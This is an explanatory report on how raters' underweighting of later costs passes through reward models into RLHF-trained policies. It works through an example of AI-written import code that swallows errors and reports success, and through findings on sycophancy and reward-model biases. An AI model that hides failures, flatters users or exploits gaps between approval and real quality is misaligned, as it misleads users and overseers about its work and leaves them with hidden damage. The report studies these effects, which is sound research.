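# How rater discounting propagates through reward models into optimized policies

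## How human comparisons become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that gives each outcome a number, and a program learns by trial and error to increase that number. For many tasks, such as writing a clear explanation or building good software, nobody knows how to write that function. But people can often tell a better result from a worse one, and RLHF builds the reward from these choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to two independent 2011 papers on learning from preferences. In the approaches it surveys, human feedback alone defines the goal.

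If the people who give the feedback share a consistent error, the basic procedure has no second source that could correct it. The error at issue here is giving too little weight to an output's later drawbacks. People usually choose between two outputs before anyone has lived with either, while some drawbacks appear weeks or years later. If people underweight these slightly, a model trained on their choices might end up with an equally slight fault, a much larger one, or a negligible one, depending on the steps between their choices and the trained model.

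### From choices to scores

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing the policy. Developers usually first train a language model on worked examples, so that it answers requests instead of just continuing text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives rough sizes for the recipe that was standard when ChatGPT came out: 10,000 worked examples, 100,000 prompts with pairs of answers for the reward model, and another 100,000 prompts for the optimization. Tülu 3, a later and fully open recipe, used about a million preference pairs.

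A rater reads a prompt and two answers to it, then picks the better answer. Developers ask for choices because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*, people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves. Some interfaces also record the strength of the preference (the early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie), but most developers then reduce each comparison to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer.

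Casper and colleagues write the rater's feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the human, x is the example shown, and ε is random noise. The later effects of x are not an input, so they can influence the feedback only to the extent that the human foresees them.

One choice carries very little information, but thousands together show how often one sort of answer beats another. To turn those frequencies into scores, developers generally use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

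P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B, and r(A) and r(B) are the outputs' scores. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Lambert's *Lecture 2* derives the formula from a simpler one, in which each output has a positive strength p and A wins with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), as if strengths were numbers of raffle tickets. Neural networks can produce negative scores, so each strength is written as e raised to the power of a score r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength then gives σ(r(A) − r(B)).

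If two outputs have equal scores, raters should choose each one 50% of the time. If output A leads by 0.5, they should choose it 62% of the time; a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. These probabilities depend only on the reward gap, the difference between the scores of two outputs or of two kinds of output. A score of 4 has no meaning by itself, because adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

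The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r. For each comparison, training lowers the "loss", −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower, so training corrects the model most strongly where its ranking contradicts the rater's. The loss doesn't include the rater's reasons, and it usually doesn't include the strength of the preference either. Meta's Llama 2 team added a term for preference strength, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing improvements.

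Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Real preferences drift and depend on how the question is framed, and a single score has to combine accuracy, tone, length and much else. Still, the fitted model can score any number of new outputs that no person has looked at, whereas having raters score them all would be prohibitively expensive. Its scores predict approval, which, as Casper and colleagues stress, can differ from what is desirable, and a model in training can exploit the difference.

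### From scores to behaviour

The model that developers now train against these scores is the policy, a word from reinforcement learning for whatever rule selects actions. A language model does not give one fixed answer to a prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible answer and draws one, so the policy is best thought of as a probability distribution over outputs. The base policy is the same model before this training. During training the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The aim is to make the following as large as possible:

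average reward − λ × KL(policy, base policy)

The subtracted part is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To estimate it, developers sample outputs from the policy, divide each output's probability under the policy by its probability under the base policy, take the logarithm, and average the results. The average is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to outputs that the base policy rarely produces.

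Suppose 10% of the base policy's answers to a request are of a certain kind, and training raises the share to 50% without changing the relative probabilities of answers within that kind or among the rest. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. With λ = 1, the change improves the training objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.51. With λ = 0.1, a rise of a little over 0.05 is enough. A smaller λ thus means more optimization pressure toward answers the reward model scores highly.

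Developers penalize a policy for moving far from its starting point because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a distant policy may produce outputs unlike any that raters compared. But this practice is changing. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that several 2026 recipes for tool-using models, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty toward a base policy and use other means to keep training stable.

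In textbook reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation, and its consequences come back as later rewards. In a standard exercise in Lambert's book, a program pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it and earns one point for every step the pole stays up. If a clumsy push topples the pole some steps later, the program loses the points it would have earned. RLHF for language models typically gives the whole answer one score, then takes the next prompt from a dataset regardless of what the answer was. (Developers can treat a long conversation as a longer episode, but even that ends with the conversation.) A harm that appears next month can therefore affect training only through the rater's estimate of it when choosing between answers.

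In this report, "discounting" refers to something raters do in their own judgments. Reinforcement learning also has a "discount factor", which shrinks rewards that arrive late, but RLHF implementations usually set it to 1, which leaves those rewards unchanged.

Developers can also use the same scores without further training. In best-of-n, they draw n outputs from a model for one prompt, score them all and keep the one with the highest reward. If four drafts score 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, the user gets the third. Like λ in training, n controls how strongly the reward model influences the output. With n = 1 there is no selection, and a larger n more strongly favours outputs that the reward model scores highly. In a common variant, rejection sampling, developers draw perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt and then train the model on the highest-scoring ones.

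### A data import that stops crashing

Suppose a small company loads customer records from a file into a database every night. One morning the import has crashed, and an employee asks an AI assistant to stop it from crashing. The crash came from a few malformed rows in the file, such as one with a missing date and another with a letter in a number field.

Output A wraps the loading step in a handler that catches every error and continues. The import now runs to the end and reports that it has finished, but the malformed rows never reach the database, and nothing records which ones they were. Output B checks each row before loading it, loads the good ones, and lists the bad ones with a reason for each. It is longer and looks fussier, since the employee asked for an import that runs and this one also reports problems with the data.

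Both outputs do what the employee asked, and A does it in fewer lines. They differ mostly in the problems they cause after someone has judged them. With A, somebody may discover in the spring that a number of customers have had no invoices since the autumn, and by then the original files may be gone. With B, somebody must maintain the extra code, but that burden is smaller and easier to foresee. Ranking B above A assumes that the records matter. For a throwaway script whose user does not care about a few lost rows, A could well be the better answer.

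Programmers call the fault in A "swallowing an error". *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, includes a short function with the same type of fault. The function tries to save some data and returns the status "ok" even if the save fails, recording the failure only in a log.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting trained models to favour outputs like A rests on four premises.

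1. Raters give deferred costs too little weight when they choose between outputs.
2. A reward model fitted to their choices learns this, and scores outputs with large deferred costs too generously.
3. Optimization turns the learned reward gap into frequent behaviour, even where the gap is small.
4. The effect gathers on hidden defects, faults that raters cannot detect with the time and information they have when judging.

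The argument depends on claims about the rater, the reward model and the optimization, and any of them could be false. Raters might weigh later costs correctly. The reward model might fail to pick up a small and noisy rater error. A strong KL penalty might keep the policy so close to its base model that wrong scores hardly change it. These claims concern only how often outputs like A appear, not how much damage they do.

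A rater who notices the catch-all handler in Output A and still chooses A is discounting the problems it may cause later. A rater who never notices the handler also chooses A, but without discounting anything, and the reward model receives the same record from both. Parris's related "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis" is that raters penalize crashes more heavily than wrong results, so training may favour code that hides its failures. This proposed explanation doesn't depend on raters thinking about the future.

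Developers now also train models on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, and on the verdicts of AI judges. The argument applies wherever the judge, human or machine, decides before the problem appears. An automatic check can expose the problem in a particular case. For example, a test that gives the import a malformed row and checks whether it is reported would fail Output A immediately, but someone has to write that test first. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), a study of code changes submitted by AI agents, found that tests covered error handling least. In Python, they missed 81% of the lines that agents had added inside error-catching blocks.

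## What it means for a rater to underweight a later cost

The first premise concerns the person who compares Output A, the import that swallows its errors, with Output B, the one that reports them. Give each output an immediate benefit b and a deferred cost c, a cost that falls due only after someone has judged it. The output's true value is b − c. The rater's score is

b − w × c

where w is the weight on deferred cost, the share of the true deferred cost that enters the rater's judgement. A rater with w = 1 counts later costs in full, and a rater with w = 0 ignores them. If a harm is uncertain, c is its average size, so a one-in-ten chance of a loss of 12 counts as 1.2.

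Suppose A's immediate advantage over B is 1.0 and its extra deferred cost is 1.2, both invented numbers on the same scale as the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. A is then worse than B by 0.2. A rater who gives the deferred cost a weight of w = 0.8 puts the difference at 1.0 − 0.8 × 1.2 = +0.04 and leans slightly toward A, even though A is worse. Any w below 1.0/1.2, or about 0.83, has the same effect.

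Some theoretical work assumes that such reversals don't happen. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, point out that if a rater's bias reverses the order of two options, no amount of data will identify the better one. They therefore study biases that can stretch or compress true values but never reorder them, reasoning that real annotators should still recognise the best action on average. A weight of 0.8 breaks that condition in the import example, because it shrinks the cost without changing the benefit, which is enough to put A ahead.

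A rater's w may fall below 1 because the rater is impatient, because somebody else will bear the later cost, or because the rater does not foresee it.

### Impatience

In the strict sense, impatience means caring less about an effect only because it comes later. Economists usually model it with exponential discounting, which multiplies a person's well-being t periods from now, u_t, by δ^t, where δ is at most 1 and usually just below it. A plan is then worth

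u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

At a discount rate of 5% a year, a cost half a year away has a weight of about 0.98, and the weight falls to 0.8 only after about four and a half years. The missing invoices in the import example are discovered within months, so ordinary discounting at that rate cannot explain the rater's choice.

Exponential discounting also implies that people never change their minds just because a date is closer. O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt this in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). They imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that virtually everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that most people would put the work off when April 1 arrived. They call this present bias, meaning that when people weigh two future moments, the earlier one gains relative weight as it approaches.

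Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), models the same tendency by adding one parameter, β:

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

A β below 1 reduces the weight of every later period by the same factor, on top of the usual discounting by δ. Laibson calls the formula "quasi-hyperbolic" because it resembles the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and people. Those curves drop steeply at first and then flatten. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the values in Laibson's graph, the weight falls from 1 to 0.59 after one period, but only to 0.54 after ten.

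The April example works with β = 0.8 and δ = 1. In February both dates are in the future, so the seven hours of work on the earlier date feel like 5.6 and the eight hours on the later date feel like 6.4, and the person prefers the earlier date. On April 1 the seven hours are immediate and count in full, while the eight hours still feel like 6.4, so the person now prefers the later date.

O'Donoghue and Rabin also analyse activities with an immediate reward and a later cost. They set δ to 1, so a person about to choose such an activity values it at v − βc, where v is the reward and c is the cost. This is the rater's score with β in place of w. A present-biased person with β = 0.8 who had to bear the later cost of the import would therefore value it at exactly +0.04.

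### What a paid rater has at stake

Each u in these formulas stands for a person's own well-being. A contractor who earns a fee for each comparison will never run the import or chase the missing invoices, and the fee is usually the same whichever output the contractor picks. When it is, the choice has no later effect on the contractor's own well-being for β to discount.

The rater might instead judge on the user's behalf, but the user's benefit also lies in the future, since nobody will run either import until after the comparison. If β shrinks both sides, the rater's calculation is 0.8 × (1.0 − 1.2) = −0.16, and the rater still prefers B, just as the earlier date is preferred in February. Present bias reverses the choice only if the rater treats the user's relief as happening now and the user's trouble as happening later. Raters may well do this when they picture themselves facing a crashed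 import, but the discounting models do not predict it. It would be a fact about how people imagine someone else's situation.

Users who rate answers to their own questions get both the benefit and the later cost, so they can be as impatient about code as about anything else. Paid raters can also be impatient, but about their own effort. Working out what a catch-all handler does with a malformed row takes several minutes, and a rater paid per comparison earns less by spending them. A rater who skips that work will miss the cost, however much weight they would have given it.

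A more obvious explanation for paid raters is that they don't bear the cost, but this alone doesn't explain a preference for A. A rater who doesn't care about the user's invoices may not care about the user's crashed import either. Such detachment reduces the weight of the benefit and the cost equally, which makes choices careless without tilting them toward A. The tilt appears if the rater has a reason to care about the immediate benefit alone. For instance, a supervisor may check a sample of the ratings the same day and ask whether the chosen answer did what the prompt requested, which gives the rater a reason to care whether the import runs but not what happens in the spring.

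### Costs the rater does not foresee

A patient and conscientious rater can also have a w of 0.8. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) study people who do not discount the future but can only estimate it. These people simulate a future event in their heads, with unbiased random errors. Because they know the simulation is noisy, they sensibly pull their estimate toward what they expected beforehand, which makes them appear to discount the future.

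In the import example, suppose a rater initially expects A and B to have equal later costs, and the errors in the rater's simulation have a quarter of the variance of the real differences between outputs. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the best estimate is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 times the simulated difference. Raters who face a true difference of 1.2 will therefore count it as 0.96 on average. They still prefer A, even though they are making the best use of what they know.

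Experience changes the result, even when the programmer's simulation is no better than before. A programmer who has learned that code like A usually costs about 0.5 more in the long run starts from that figure and arrives, on average, at an estimate of 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.06. This is more than A's immediate advantage, so the programmer narrowly prefers B.

Raters can also overestimate later costs. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished attempt by imagining how it is likely to continue, and that their preference may reverse when they imagine a worse continuation. A reviewer who once lost a week to a swallowed error might expect disaster from every catch-all handler, which would put their w above 1. The premise therefore requires that raters give later costs too little weight on average, not just that they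 judge the future imperfectly.

### Why one comparison cannot tell them apart

As a rough model, w is a product:

w = foresight × concern × patience

The weight w is the product of foresight, concern and patience. Foresight is the share of the later cost that the rater expects, concern is how much the rater minds a cost to the user relative to an equal benefit to the user, and patience is the discount factor for time. A rater has a w of 0.8 if any one of these is 0.8 and the other two are 1, and a w of about 0.8 if all three are 0.93. All of these raters see +0.04, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind would improve the estimate of w without revealing its factors.

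A single choice of A does not even show that w is below 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters who count the whole cost would still choose A 45% of the time, compared with 51% for raters with a w of 0.8.

Economists have the same difficulty with choices about money and health. In *Time discounting and time preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reviewed three decades of experiments and found "spectacular variation" in the discount rates the studies implied. They stress that researchers must separate time preference from the many other considerations that affect choices over time. The formula doesn't separate them. Laibson took it from a 1968 model that Phelps and Pollak devised to describe altruism between generations, so the same β can stand for impatience about one's own future or limited concern about somebody else's.

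A developer who wants to raise w has to know which factor is low. If raters are impatient, it may be enough to instruct them to judge each import as if they had to run it for a year. If they have a reason to favour what a supervisor will see today, the developer needs to change their incentives, perhaps by tying some of their pay to how well the chosen output works over time. Neither measure helps raters who don't know what happens to a malformed row. They need information, such as the result of running both imports on a damaged file.

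Developers can also find out why raters underweighted the loss by trying these remedies one at a time. If raters switch to B as soon as they see a list of the lost rows, they already cared enough about the loss but hadn't foreseen it.

### Evidence that raters underweight later costs

A literature search found no study that measures w for people who rate AI outputs. To measure it, an experimenter could take pairs of outputs in which one has a known immediate advantage, vary that output's deferred cost, and find the point at which raters split evenly. If an advantage of 1.0 balances a deferred cost of 1.25, w is 0.8. The main difficulty is determining the true deferred cost, which for software might require someone to maintain both versions for months.

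Papers on RLHF more often state the premise as background. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, write that annotators "may neglect longer-term consequences", and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists myopia among the human biases that could influence ratings. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgements collected during an interaction can mislead when the consequences come later. These are reasonable conjectures from general psychology. Horter and colleagues test a way to reduce the influence of suspect choices on the reward model. They use preference labels that they skewed toward biased answers themselves, by default three to one. The smaller of their two question sets covers eight biases, among them anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy, but not present bias.

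In earlier work on reward learning, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated short-sighted raters. The raters chose between two paths on a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, and a learner had to infer each colour's reward from their choices. The raters discounted each further step by a factor γ, so with γ = 0.9, a tile ten steps along counted for only about a third of its value. Even with a perfect model of this bias, the learner could recover the rewards well only over a limited range of γ. The researchers chose the degree of myopia themselves, so their simulations show how short-sighted choices affect a learner, but not how short-sighted people are. In a separate study, seven human participants made close to optimal comparisons, but they were comparing paths on a small grid, where little about the consequences could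 be hidden.

The best evidence from real people concerns personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them excessively. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

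Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. After reading them, they were also more convinced they were right, and 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

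This fits the premise, since a reply that feels good now gets the higher rating even though it probably serves the person worse later. Participants in the live conversations would bear some of that later cost themselves, so indifference to other people's costs cannot fully explain the ratings. Poor foresight seems a more likely explanation. Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair", and in the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective.

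However, Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the exchange and did not track the relationships afterwards. According to their 2025 preprint of the same work, the non-sycophantic chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of being scolded. Because the experiments did not quantify the later cost, they do not yield a value for w.

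AI judges may weigh the future quite differently from people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that language models' discount rates varied greatly between trials and often missed the theoretical point of indifference by a factor of 100 to 400, whereas people answered consistently more than 90% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning made the problem worse in a model with 4 billion parameters, producing economic-sounding justifications for taking the immediate option, such as the risk of inflation over a seven-day delay. That model is tiny by current standards, and choosing between sooner and later rewards is a different task from judging code. The search also found no measurement of w for the stronger models that now judge code.

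## How the reward model learns the raters' discount

A reward model learns only from which output won each comparison, so the raters' discount can affect its scores only by changing how often outputs like A beat outputs like B.

### From a preference rate to a reward gap

Run backwards, the Bradley-Terry formula turns a preference rate into a reward gap:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the share of comparisons that A wins, and the right-hand side is its log-odds. In the import example, raters with a w of 0.8 prefer A 51% of the time, which gives a gap of +0.04. Raters who count the later cost in full prefer A 45% of the time, which gives −0.20, the true difference in value. This shift of six percentage points is enough to make the reward model rank the two imports in the wrong order.

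The size of the error follows from the definition of the rater's score. A reward model that fits the raters exactly learns b − w × c for each output, whereas the true value is b − c. It therefore overstates A's lead over B by

(1 − w) × (A's deferred cost − B's deferred cost)

For the two imports, the error is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, the distance from −0.20 to +0.04. The error doesn't depend on the immediate benefit. The raters' discount causes no error between two outputs with equal later costs. If A's later cost exceeded B's by 12 instead of 1.2, the error would be 2.4.

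Careless mistakes instead shrink every gap toward zero, but they don't reverse a ranking unless raters make them more than half the time. If raters click the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, A's share falls from 51% to 50.8% and the gap shrinks from 0.04 to about 0.03.

### Why more raters do not remove a shared tilt

After 100 comparisons of the two imports, A's measured win rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so either import might come out ahead by luck. After 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.5 points and a rate of 51% is two standard errors above an even split, so the extra labels have made the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. No developer compares one pair of outputs 10,000 times, but training a reward model has much the same effect because it pools labels from many pairs with similar features.

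Adding raters does help if some underweight the later cost and others overweight it. Suppose half the raters have a w of 0.8 and the other half a w of 1.2. The second half choose A only 39% of the time, and the combined rate is 45%, the same as if everyone had counted the later cost in full. If the second half have a w of 1 instead, the combined rate is 48% and the gap is −0.08. The reward model then ranks the imports correctly but still scores A too high.

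Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write down a simple model of such mixtures. Their hypothesis is that raters who work for long periods under distressing conditions come to favour replies that offer immediate emotional validation. Let P₀ be the normal probability that a rater chooses a certain output, f the fraction of labels that raters give in the altered state, and s the amount by which that state raises the probability. The observed rate is then

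P = P₀ + f × s

With f at 20% and s at 15 points, a rate of 50% becomes 53%, and the reward gap goes from zero to about 0.12. The formula does not include the number of raters. A discount on later costs would enter the formula in the same way. If every rater in the import example has a w of 0.8, then f is 1 and s is six points.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also consider raters whose errors are correlated, perhaps because they work for the same vendor on the same schedule. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent raters that such a group is worth:

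effective number = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

When raters' judgements are correlated within clusters, the effective number of independent raters is N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where N is the total number of raters, n is the number in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between judgements within a cluster. For 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 with a ρ of 0.1, that is about 48. The average shift is still 3 points, but the standard error of a measured rate rises from 1.6 points to about 7, so a developer auditing the labels would probably miss the shift. Comparing raters with each other wouldn't reveal it either, because raters who share a bias agree with one another.

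These values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, and they present rater stress as a hypothesis to test. But their distinction between random and shared error doesn't depend on these values.

A simulation in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) gives some experimental support. The system learns to predict human ratings by combining the scores of several AI judges. Its predictions held up under some noise in the ratings, but consistent distortions did much more damage. When these distortions affected half the data, the system explained less than 40% of the variation in ratings. One of them made simulated raters score everything too high or too low. That error would cancel out when a rater compares two outputs, so the result applies only loosely to pairwise choices.

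### When a whole kind of output gains a higher reward

So far the gap has been between two particular imports, but the effect on training depends on whether the reward model favours a whole kind of output, such as code that swallows errors. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens for a different fault, agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed. For each prompt, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake, then compare the two groups' average rewards.

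Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two correcting ones, say nothing about which group is better. Shapira and colleagues therefore look only at mixed pairs, with one answer from each group, and define a "mixed-pair bias statistic":

B = the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

P is now the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair, and each answer counts in proportion to how often the base policy produces it.

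Their Theorem 4 shows that, for raters whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the agreeing answers get a higher average reward if and only if B is above zero. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to assign any score to any answer. Under those conditions, the training loss is lowest when the predicted preference rate for each pair equals the raters' actual rate, which makes the reward gap in each pair equal to its log-odds. Averaged over all mixed pairs, the reward gaps give the difference between the groups' average rewards and the log-odds give B, so that difference equals B.

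Real choices rarely follow the formula exactly, and Theorem 5 allows for this. Suppose that all preference rates in mixed pairs, both actual and predicted, lie between m and 1 − m, and let ε be the average size of the difference between the actual and predicted rates. Then

average reward gap ≥ B − ε / (m × (1 − m))

If the rates lie between 20% and 80% and B is 0.12, the theorem guarantees a positive gap as long as the predictions are off by less than 1.9 points on average. For a B of 0.04, the tilt in the import example, they must be off by less than about 0.6 points. A reward model trained on real data could easily be off by more than that, and then the theorem no longer guarantees which kind of output scores higher. This weakens the second premise when the raters' tilt is very small.

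Shapira and colleagues also construct a case in which the poor fit reverses the result. The raters tend to prefer answer b to d, d to c, and c to b. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best-fitting reward model gives the agreeing group an average reward that is lower by 0.07, even though B is 0.32.

They also warn that a kind of output can win most of its comparisons and still have a lower average reward, because log-odds change faster near the extremes. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. Suppose that 95% of error-swallowing imports beat error-reporting ones 55% of the time, while the other 5% are so visibly broken that they win only 1% of the time. Error-swallowing imports then win 52% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are 0.95 × 0.20 − 0.05 × 4.60, or about −0.04. However, the 95% that look fine still outscore the error-reporting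 imports by 0.20, and optimization can favour those alone.

Applying these theorems to deferred costs is an inference. The algebra uses agreement only to sort answers into two groups, so "swallows errors" and "reports errors" would work equally well. The evidence that B is positive in practice is harder to extend to deferred costs, and even for sycophancy it is mixed. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of prompts containing a user's mistake, and scored them with three public reward models. The correcting answers had the higher average reward on most prompts, and the agreeing answers did on roughly 30 to 40%. The study did not collect raters' choices on the same prompts, so it can't show how much of the preference for agreeing answers came from raters. Some of that preference may also reflect style, since the model that wrote the answers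 was given different instructions for each group.

### Whether reward models exceed their raters' bias

The theorems describe a reward model that reproduces its raters' judgments faithfully. To test whether real ones do, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models with people on the same pairs of answers. They tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten by the model and differed mainly in the feature. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset scored it.

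The reward models gave the longer version a higher score in 60.1% of pairs, while the majority of judges preferred it in 33.7%. The reward models favored the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and the majority of judges did in 20.9%. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Some of that disagreement must come from noise in the human votes, because the judges of length scored only 72% on a measure of agreement whose minimum is 67%.

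Reward models did not show this excess for every feature. They strongly favoured lists, but so did people, and the models' preference for sycophantic answers was slightly weaker than people's. But three commercial language models from 2024 and 2025, which the study used as judges, chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify slight patterns in their training data. On average, the five features had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices on the same pairs. But the figures for jargon also fit a simpler explanation, that the models may have failed to separate jargon from the qualities that usually accompany it. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer had won 54.4% of the time. It had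 probably won because of other qualities, such as expertise, since people mostly rejected jargon when they saw it in isolation. The reward models chose the answer with jargon 47.5% of the time, which is between the two human rates. Length fits this explanation less well, since its correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data as in the test pairs.

A reward model could make either kind of error about later problems. Short code with no checks is often the best answer to a simple request, and raters who choose it for such requests are not discounting anything. If the reward model learns to score code higher because it lacks checks, it will overrate Output A even when its raters have a w of 1.

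An older experiment shows that a reward model can learn a bias from very little data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every comparison containing a certain format from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted answer always won. Without the added pairs, the reward model preferred the version of an answer with a list 51% of the time. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 comparisons, the rate rose to 77.5%. For bold text, it rose from 57.5% to 88%.

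The added pairs gave an unusually strong signal, because the two answers differed only in format and the label was always the same. Raters who slightly discount later problems would produce a much weaker signal in each comparison. But the rest of the data did not contradict the added pairs, and that may be common in practice. If one comparison in a hundred depends on how the code handles errors, the reward model must learn about error handling mostly from that one, and the other 99 do little to dilute the bias in its label. The 57.5% for bold text also shows that a reward model can have a bias that no label in its preference data explains.

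Newer reward models still have these problems. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five in *One Bias After Another*, including the leader of a standard benchmark. Several recent ones, trained on data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers, penalized length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with an expression of doubt, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the one that expressed doubt. This bias toward confidence may be the closest of those measured to the import example, since Output B also draws attention to a problem that Output A leaves out.

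### Correcting the reward model

Developers may be able to reduce a bias that a reward model has learned before they optimize a policy. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models further on pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. This cut the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, although disagreement rose slightly for lists and sycophancy.

Other methods edit the reward model directly. Fein and colleagues compared the model's activations for long and short answers, took the average difference as the direction that represents length, and removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. The method reduced biases related to length, expressions of doubt and the order of answers. It did not work well for sycophancy, which does not seem to correspond to a single direction.

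*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the reward model's last layer, which converts the activations into a score. The method learns how the activations vary with seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. It then reduces the last layer's dependence on whichever of these most affect the scores in a new dataset. Across five reward models, accuracy on three tests of bias rose by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The largest gain, from 33% to 51%, came on a test in which style conflicts with what people preferred, and accuracy there is still close to guessing.

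The benefits carried over to trained policies. When Liu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, against an edited reward model instead of the original, its score for unnecessary verbosity fell from 0.74 to 0.58 and its sycophancy score from 0.08 to 0.04. An AI evaluator also rated its answers slightly higher in quality. Known surface biases are therefore not an inevitable result of learning from raters.

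The method selects attributes automatically, but someone has to write the list it selects from, and none of the seven attributes on that list describes problems that appear later. A developer could add "swallows errors" by supplying pairs of programs in which one swallows errors and the other doesn't. Adding "will cause problems months from now" is much harder, because the developer would need to know which programs will.

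Reward models built on rubrics have a similar limitation. They score an output by adding up weighted judgements about listed behaviours, so they are less able to learn a bias that depends on something the rubric leaves out. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes one fitted to preferences that the language model Gemma expressed while following Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models. The reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight even though those principles discourage it. Developers can prevent this by forbidding positive weights on undesirable behaviours, if the rubric lists them.

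Some recent tools find biases that nobody specified in advance. *UNMASK* (2026) describes one that detected the familiar length and formatting patterns in a preference benchmark. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain why one answer outscored another. They test each explanation by adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. For one reward model, these edits changed both scores as predicted for 48% of their best explainer's explanations, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's.

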